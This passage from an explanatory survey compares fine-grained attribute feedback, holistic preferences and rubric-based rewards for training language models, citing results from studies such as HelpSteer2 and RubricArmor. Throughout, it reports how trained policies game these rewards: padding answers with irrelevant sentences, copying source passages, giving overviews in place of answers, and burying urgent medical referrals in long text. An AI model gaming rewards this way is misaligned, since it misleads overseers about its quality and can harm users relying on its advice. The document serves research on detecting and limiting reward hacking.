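These are attribute judgments. Calling something an error implies that less of it is better, but not whether a false sentence is worse than a missing one. The agreement figures also include agreement by chance. Annotators found information missing from 75% of the answers, so two people marking answers at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement of 85% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

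For the holistic version, the same annotators compared four answers to each question, giving six pairs, and could declare ties. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid the same. The comparison holds the annotators and the time per question roughly constant, but not the number of answers they read. Annotators who marked errors also wrote a corrected version of the answer.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it does, and the factuality model scores whole sentences the same way. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. It learned from 6,821 pairs of answers that a program, rather than an annotator, had ranked. The program ranked the answers in each pair by how well the passage sentences they drew on matched those used for the annotator's corrected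 version.

The policy receives each reward at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the text it applies to. At token t,

reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ − β log(P(t) / P₀(t)),

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the relevance, factuality and completeness scores for any unit that ends at t, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the original model. P(t) is the probability that the policy gives to the token, P₀(t) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

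The main experiment used weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. A short sentence that is relevant and true scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points, while one that is relevant but false scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. A true but irrelevant sentence scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if the factuality model finds no error in it. Padding an answer with such sentences can therefore raise its total, although annotators marked irrelevance as an error. This happens because factuality has a larger weight than relevance and the scores are added up instead of averaged.

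### Fewer errors, but little difference overall

Annotators checked 200 answers from each policy. The policy trained on marked errors made fewer factual and relevance errors than the one trained on holistic comparisons. The holistic policy made fewer factual errors than the original model but wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text. Annotators also compared the two trained policies' answers for completeness. They judged the answer from the policy trained on marked errors more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and the holistic policy's answer more complete in 9.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

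The difference in overall quality was smaller. Annotators preferred the policy trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the holistic policy in 24.5% (49 wins), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The result is still encouraging because the holistic policy had trained on this kind of judgment.

The holistic baseline was weak, however. Its reward model predicted only 57.2% of annotators' choices, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that narrower questions are less ambiguous. But the completeness labels were calculated, which may have made them easier to predict than human choices.

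A second experiment, on toxic language, shows that part of the gain may be unrelated to attributes. An existing toxicity detector scored text from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence minus its score after it.

Suppose toxicity starts at 0 and is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The three sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5, while the single reward for the whole text is +0.5. The two totals differ by the same constant for all texts that start at the same toxicity, so the two methods rank finished texts identically and differ only in when they give the reward.

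Rewarding the model after each sentence reduced toxicity much more than giving it a single reward for the whole text. Wu and colleagues sampled four texts for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity among them. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. The policy with sentence-level rewards also wrote more fluent text, by an automatic measure. Both kinds of reward came from the same detector and measured the same attribute, so the improvement came from locating toxicity within the text rather than from dividing quality into attributes.

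### Removing or reweighting a reward

Wu and colleagues tested whether all three rewards were needed by removing one at a time and retraining the policy. The reward models produced the first three scores in the table. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of text in which these models detected no error.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
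|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Its answers became 76% longer, and its completeness score nearly tripled. This is reward hacking caused by a missing criterion, even though the remaining rewards came from detailed human feedback. Without the factuality reward, the policy gave short, direct answers and made up more of them.

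Smaller changes to the weights also affected the responses. With the other two weights fixed, lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average response length from 75 to 110. The share of sentences without a detected factual error rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, while the share of text that passed the relevance check fell from 63.7% to 42.5%. Wu and colleagues present adjusting the weights as a way to adapt a policy to different users.

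The annotators' error labels don't determine how to weight the three rewards. The same labels are consistent with all of these policies, from the shortest answers to the longest, and nobody asked the annotators how much irrelevant text they would accept for a more complete answer. Wu and colleagues chose the final weights by trying combinations until they found one that balanced the three rewards and let all of them rise during training.

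### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

A fair comparison also needs both kinds of feedback on the same responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 requests with two responses each. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

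The four narrower ratings are attribute judgments. Helpfulness is close to a holistic judgment, except that the annotator scores each response separately. The final choice is a holistic comparison, although the annotation guidelines settled some trade-offs in advance. Annotators had to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses were tied in every other way, they had to prefer the shorter one, which is an all-else-equal preference set by the designers rather than the annotators.

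Annotators' original preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. The two higher figures describe only the pairs that remained after filtering. The filtering did help training, which used 6,766 pairs.

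The table shows RewardBench results for reward models built on the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The models trained on ratings learned to predict the scores (regression), and the others used the Bradley-Terry model.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
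| Helpfulness rating, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one, the penalty is 1.31 for "slightly better" and 3.94 for "much better". With this change, reward models trained on preferences did about as well as those trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters less than using everything the annotators reported.

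The results don't support decomposition. Adding the four narrower ratings to helpfulness lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, a difference small enough to treat as a tie. The narrower ratings produced no clear gain even though the researchers had chosen the weights for the five ratings by searching for the best score on RewardBench itself, which should have favored the model that used all five.

The best model was trained on answers to two nearly holistic questions, first how helpful a response is and then which of two responses is better. Comparisons can detect differences that a fixed rating scale misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Adding the comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7%. To check whether a second stage of training alone explained the improvement, Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into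 preferences and trained on those instead. Accuracy was then 92.9%, no better than with ratings alone, so the improvement depended on the annotators' comparisons.

More detailed feedback didn't always help. Models trained to write out an annotator's reasons before choosing a response scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for similar models trained only to choose. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed form.

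A further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1%, the highest on RewardBench in October 2024. Those scores are now dated, but few later experiments match the two kinds of feedback as closely.

### Attribute ratings as a second training task

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on HelpSteer2's five ratings helps a reward model stay accurate when a policy is trained to raise the scores it gives. RewardBench doesn't test this. They trained a single model with one output that predicts which response people prefer and another that predicts the ratings. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the text, so training on the ratings can change how the model predicts preferences.

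Zhang and colleagues used ratings only for responses already in the preference data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They made the test harder by taking its requests from a different dataset. As in Go and colleagues' experiments, they used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality.

Training the preference and rating outputs together worked better than every other method tested, both for training a policy and for choosing the best of up to 405 responses. Using only the preference output worked about as well as averaging it with the predicted ratings. Training on the ratings had evidently improved the preference prediction itself, so there was no need to choose weights for the five attributes afterwards.

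Training two separate models and averaging their scores was less reliable. The averaged score limited reward hacking during policy training, but it was worse than the preference model alone at selecting responses. The separate attribute model was weak, and averaging added its errors to the final score.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a response with a high preference score s has an average attribute score of at least cs − ε, where c and ε are constants. One assumption is that the attribute ratings and the preferences are positively related overall, which is reasonable for HelpSteer2. The guarantee covers only the average, so a response could still score highly on four attributes and badly on correctness.

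These results support adding attribute ratings to holistic comparisons. They are weaker evidence for splitting judgments into attributes, because one of the five ratings is overall helpfulness. Some or all of the gain may come from asking a nearly holistic question in a second format, as it did in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

### When the list leaves out what matters

Attribute labels can also make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 computer-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The holistic reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The attribute-based models first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as brightness, distortion and whether the image showed the right objects, then combined these predictions in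 a weighted sum, much like Go and colleagues' compositional models.

Both kinds of model were trained on the same images and used to predict the same human ratings. However, AI systems supplied the attribute judgments, so the comparison didn't test attribute judgments from people.

With the same number of training images, the holistic model predicted ratings of new images more accurately than the attribute-based model. Its advantage was larger when both had the same budget, because each extra attribute requires another paid label. But the attribute-based model's lower accuracy didn't lead to noticeably worse selections among newly generated images. People preferred the holistic model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute-based model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time.

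In the same test, people also said which image in an existing pair they preferred on each of eight attributes. They were unsure about distortion in 31.3% of cases and about humor in 98.6%. Answering all eight questions took an average of 186 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the overall preference. Wu and colleagues found no such difference in time between their two tasks, probably because reading several long answers takes up much of the time in a holistic comparison.

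Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule. An image counted as good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The outcome now depended on which attributes the model could use:

- With exactly those three attributes, the attribute-based model beat the holistic one.
- Adding the other five made little difference.
- With only the other five, accuracy fell sharply.

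In this experiment, attribute labels helped when the list included the attributes that determined the preference. The artificial rule guaranteed that a complete list existed. With real ratings, the researchers could only guess what people had considered, and the AI-supplied labels may also have been wrong.

### Saying what to change

Annotators can also say what is wrong without scoring every attribute. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers and ticked reasons for each highlight, such as "it's too wordy". They also chose the better of two answers.

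In each of these highlights, the annotator judges an attribute of a particular passage and approves or disapproves of it. An annotator who marks a passage "too wordy" would shorten that passage but doesn't necessarily prefer shorter answers in general.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answer, then revised one disliked passage at a time. Each revision formed a training pair with the version before it, and the revision counted as the better of the two. These pairs are close to single-attribute pairs, although the model could also change nearby text and one passage could have several faults. No annotator checked whether each revision was an improvement.

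Annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss's kappa of 0.47), and hardly at all on which passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that different highlights don't necessarily mean the annotators disagreed, since nobody had asked them to mark every fault. One annotator might have agreed with a complaint that only another made. A developer can't tell from a missing highlight whether the annotator approved of the passage or just didn't mention it.

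The full task took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer. The next table shows the resulting policies' Elo scores from human ratings. The original model scored 1383.

| Training pairs | Number | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two original answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first fault revised | 277 | 1525 |
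| Original answer and a version with every fault revised | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive versions, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the first and last rows means that people would prefer the last policy's answer to the first's about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because the ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 requests.

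Using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points, so the number of pairs wasn't the main cause of the gain. Revising one fault at a time also did no better than revising all of them together. With 277 pairs each, the two methods scored 1620 and 1612. The large improvement over ranked answers appeared even when the two answers in a pair differed in many ways, as long as one was a thorough revision of the other.

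That suggests the revised text helped more than separating the faults did. It's unclear how much the annotators contributed, because CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test revisions based on the model's own criticism. The policies that used revisions had also first learned to imitate the fully revised answers, while the policy that used ranked answers started from the original model. Imitation alone gave a rating of 1377, no better than the original, but it may have made the next stage of training more effective.

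### Many labels instead of one score

*Beyond Binary Preference* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer list of attributes to train image generators. Painting experts first defined 246 pairs of good and bad attributes under seven headings, including composition, color and brushwork. An AI agent then used the list to judge the attributes of 10,277 paintings.

The generators were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps to create an image. Meng and colleagues first trained a helper model to associate the attributes with images. At each step, the helper made two predictions of how to remove the noise, one to get a painting with the good attributes and one to get a painting with the bad ones. The final model learned to follow the first prediction and avoid the second. Both predictions started from the same noisy painting, so training didn't need pairs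 of finished images.

To test whether detailed labels help, Meng and colleagues simplified the labels on the same paintings. The table shows the average number of bad attributes the agent found in newly generated images and a score from ImageReward, a separate model of people's overall preferences.

| Feedback | Bad attributes | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| One average score for each painting | 5.84 | 0.519 |
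| A good or bad label under each of seven headings | 5.27 | 0.930 |
| The full list of attributes | 5.18 | 0.931 |

The starting model also produced 5.84 bad attributes per image, so training on a single score did not reduce that number. Training on seven simple labels gave 86% of the improvement from the full list. This looks like a benefit of decomposition, since both simpler versions came from the same judgments. However, the first row also used a training method based on scores instead of preferences, which may explain part of the difference.

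The agent that labeled the training data also counted the faults, so the final model may have learned the agent's tendencies. On a stronger generator, FLUX, the new method left 3.78 bad attributes per image, compared with 4.40 for direct preference optimization. But the two methods scored almost the same on four measures of preference and visual appeal. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, attribute-level training improved the attributes it targeted without a clear gain in overall preference.

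### Holding one attribute fixed

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, asked people to compare videos that matched on a chosen attribute, which none of these experiments did with responses. Video generators make clean slow-motion clips more easily than fast ones, so annotators often have to choose between a nearly still clip and a lively one with distorted limbs. They tend to choose the still clip, and a generator trained on their choices produces less motion. Motion and visual quality are confounded here, as length and correctness are in text.

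To keep the motion similar, the researchers added different random noise to two copies of a real video and had the generator remove it from each. The two results had roughly the same movements but differed in detail. Annotators still answered a holistic question, "Which is better?", but motion could no longer affect their choice much. These pairs hold one attribute fixed and let the others vary, which is the reverse of a single-attribute pair.

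After training on the matched pairs, the generator's videos kept their motion, but they had lower visual quality and matched the requests less well than after training on ordinary pairs. Wu, Kag and colleagues attribute these drawbacks to the lack of variety within the matched pairs. Single-attribute pairs of text could have the same drawbacks, since they vary even less.

The researchers then asked for a preference on each short segment, such as one second, instead of on the whole clip. In more than 60% of pairs, each video won at least one segment, which a single overall choice would have hidden. Trained on these labels, the generator kept most of its motion. It also matched ordinary training on visual quality, consistency over time and fit to the request, with a third as much labeled data.

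Annotators judged each second as a whole rather than by attribute, so the segment labels show when one video was better, but not whether the reason was a distorted hand, a flickering background or something else.

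## Rewards built from lists of criteria, and how models exploit them

With a rubric, developers choose the criteria before anyone judges a response. A judge model applies the weighted criteria, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. Policies have found ways to exploit these rewards, even though developers can read every criterion and might therefore hope that the rewards are harder to exploit than a holistic score.

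### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose developers write the following rubric for the question about taking two medicines together. The weights for essential, important and optional criteria come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Criterion | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking the two medicines together | Essential | 1.0 |
| Gives the usual dose of each medicine | Important | 0.7 |
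| Lists common side effects | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what each medicine treats | Optional | 0.3 |

The usual reward is the share of the total weight that a response earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge model decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer with the warning and the doses earns 1.7 of the 2.7 points, a reward of 0.63. An answer with only the warning earns 0.37. An answer with everything except the warning also earns 0.63.

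Scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores assumes that the criteria are independent, as any additive value function does. Under this rubric, an answer earns 0.7 points for the doses whether or not it gives a warning.

Most of the experiments on rubric rewards train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same request, and each answer gets an advantage:

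advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a group contains the three answers above, the answer with only the warning has an advantage of −1.41, and the other two have +0.71 each. Training therefore encourages the answer without a warning as strongly as the answer with both a warning and doses.

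### Gains over a single score

Models also exploit rewards that are not built from rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring the over-optimization of learned reward models in 2023. As a policy trained against such a model, its "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell.

Rubrics can still produce better policies than single scores. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with several different rewards, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge for all of them. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 health questions and tested the policies on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. For some rewards, the judge or the language model that wrote the rubrics could consult a reference answer.

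| Reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric for each question | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics and reference answers helped by similar amounts in both columns. The rubrics' advantage didn't depend on a more capable model writing them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics itself, without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%.

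For the rubric rewards in this table, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave the response one score from 1 to 10, so the rewards are not weighted sums. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, this method did better overall than adding up separate verdicts. It is close to a holistic judgment with the criteria stated first, so its success supports telling the judge what matters rather than adding up verdicts.

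HealthBench also favors policies trained on rubrics, because it scores responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading there too. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids that problem. The best rubric method's relative gain over the single score was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) included holistic reward models in their comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests. To find criteria that the request didn't spell out, the model first looked at responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. A larger judge model scored two responses to each request from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, with help from small programs where code could check the item. The response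 with the higher weighted average was labeled preferred, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

They repeated the procedure with other ways of choosing the preferred response, including the same judge without a checklist and two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
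|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only source that improved the policy on all four of these benchmarks and on IFEval. Their advantage over reward models was clearest on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a response meets a list of requirements. Skywork did better on the two tests of general assistance, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. In the cleaner comparison, which used the same judge, the checklist did better on every benchmark.

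Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also trained one policy on a single score and another on human-written rubrics. The policy trained on rubrics scored higher on AlpacaEval, 46.4% to 42.2%, although the two rewards came from different judge models.

All three studies therefore compare rubrics with holistic rewards under the same training method. The amount of optimization may still differ, because the same number of training steps can change two policies by different amounts. The studies also compare the finished policies rather than tracking how far the training reward diverges from true quality. They are evidence that a policy can learn more from rubrics, but they don't establish whether it exploits rubrics less than holistic rewards.

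In one early trial, the policies exploited the checklists by sometimes giving an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. After noticing this, Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

### When the judge model is wrong

A policy can earn points without improving because of a judge error, an omission from the rubric, or an aggregation error, and each calls for a different remedy. In the medicine example, the judge might credit a warning that isn't there. The rubric might omit a criterion against false statements, so that they don't lower the score. An aggregation error would occur if the rubric were complete and the judge were right about every criterion, but the answer without a warning still scored 0.63 because points from easier criteria made up for the missing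 warning.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured judge errors by training the same policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the responses, but its grades were not used in the reward. On medical answers written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

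Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, and calculated

share of wrong credits = weight of the wrong new credits / weight of all new credits.

If an answer about medicines gains credit for the warning and the doses, and the whole panel rejects the warning, the share is 1.0/1.7, or 59%. The actual shares were as follows.

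| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains in medicine therefore came from criteria the judge had wrongly credited. On the policy's answers from before training, the same judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. A judge that looks fairly accurate on ordinary answers can still be a poor guide to improvement, because training favors whatever the judge credits, including its mistakes.

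On HealthBench, which the researchers used as a separate check, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as warning about the medicines without saying when to call a doctor. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the response covered the right topic but not the specific point. The grading instructions told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

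A stronger judge clearly helps, but the judge must assess every response in every group during training, so developers have a reason to use a cheap one. The stronger judge that Yang, Guo and colleagues used for evaluation cost 20 times as much per word as their training judge.

Another option is to stop training before the errors take over. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes ten answers to each request with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute

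gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The probabilities are those the policy assigns to the answers it has just written. At first those answers are much less likely without the rubric, so the gap is well below zero. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In each of the four training runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. With the weak judge, the training reward didn't help in deciding when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

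### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make the judge's errors harder to exploit by changing the rubric at every step. They first trained Qwen3 models on fixed rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same policies on separate benchmarks. In medicine, Claude's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern with learned reward models. If GPT-4o-mini had always been too generous by the same amount, the two scores would have moved together.

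Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria before each reward calculation. Every answer to a request is scored with the same shortened rubric, so the scores stay comparable, and the selection changes at the next step. A trick for satisfying one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to look well organized, should then earn points only some of the time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly interpret rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria.

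Dropout makes the reward noisier for an answer whose lead comes from one criterion than for an answer with the same total lead spread over several. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. The extra noise may slow the policy in learning to do well on a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

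The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, all three runs peaked near step 200, and the score then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Across model sizes, the largest late gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. In medicine, the best scores hardly differ, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have worked about as well. Each result comes from a single run.

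Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises that to 50%, and this further improved Claude's scores in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group lowered scores. In medicine, the late score fell to 27.0%, below the score from ordinary training.

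### What the list leaves out

Even a perfect judge can't deduct points for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the three-model panel compared the policy's answers with the original model's, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts if it was given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% if it wasn't.

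The panel also rated the answers on a seven-point scale. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The raters were language models, which may put too much weight on brevity. But the loss of factual correctness is hard to excuse in medical advice, and it showed up only in judgments that weren't tied to the rubric.

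The researchers suggest that the rubrics were unbalanced. They classified 12,956 criteria by whether each rewarded the presence of something (such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading) or the absence of a fault. The second group included criteria that required the judge to check whether a statement was true.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
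| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The rubric mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the policy lost little by adding material. Its answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The physician-written criteria in HealthBench also put most of their weight (76.1%) on presence, so the imbalance is not limited to rubrics written by language models. People can list the facts that a good answer about two medicines should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead.

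Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem disappeared.

### Finding the missing criteria

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions in rubrics before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms that the response gets full marks, and a third confirms that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the defective response no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the rubric still covers everything it should.

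In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. The attacker writes that Paris is the capital and is in Asia, and the repaired rubric adds a check for the extra error. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision.

The researchers measured the quality of the rubrics by how often the better of two responses scored higher under them. The table shows the average over nine test sets. One language model wrote all the rubrics.

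| How the language model wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly from the request | 70.11% |
| Best earlier method | 73.97% |
| Repairs based on described defects, without writing a response | 71.69% |
| Repairs based on responses without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.09% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric thus helped little, and most of the gain came from testing the rubric against a specific bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

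The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 requests with rubrics from different methods. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With its rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 33.64%, compared with 30.24% with directly written rubrics and 28.93% before training. The researchers didn't track a gold score during training, so these results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The attacks also search for responses with full marks, so they would miss a policy that skips the warning and collects the other points.

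Rezaei and colleagues instead add criteria during training, when the policy's new behaviors are visible. At each step, a language model compares a response from the current policy with one from an earlier version, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons per request produce about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed. Some directly target gaming, for example by requiring that a response avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

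They support the method with a bound on the harm that omissions can do. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed criteria and some missing ones. Then

size of the error in the training update ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where the update is the average direction in which the reward pushes the policy's parameters, and G measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to those parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 2, finding one with a weight of 1 halves the bound. The result assumes that adding up criteria is correct, so it doesn't cover aggregation errors.

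The next table compares policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores are win rates.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
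| The same, plus criteria from comparisons | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing two responses was a better source of new criteria than examining one. But adjusting for response length shrinks the gains on AlpacaEval. Human-written rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 points but slightly lowered the adjusted one. The criteria from comparisons added 8.6 points to the unadjusted rate and 2.4 to the adjusted rate. Much of the apparent improvement on this benchmark may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers.

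The comparisons also don't show what people want, because a language model determines which differences matter, which direction is better and how much weight each new criterion gets. If the model is biased toward long answers, that bias can end up in the rubric.

### When easy criteria make up for an essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a rubric reward can fail even with the right criteria, because of how the formula combines them. The study trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics, combining the criteria in a weighted sum, and then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

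Training the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

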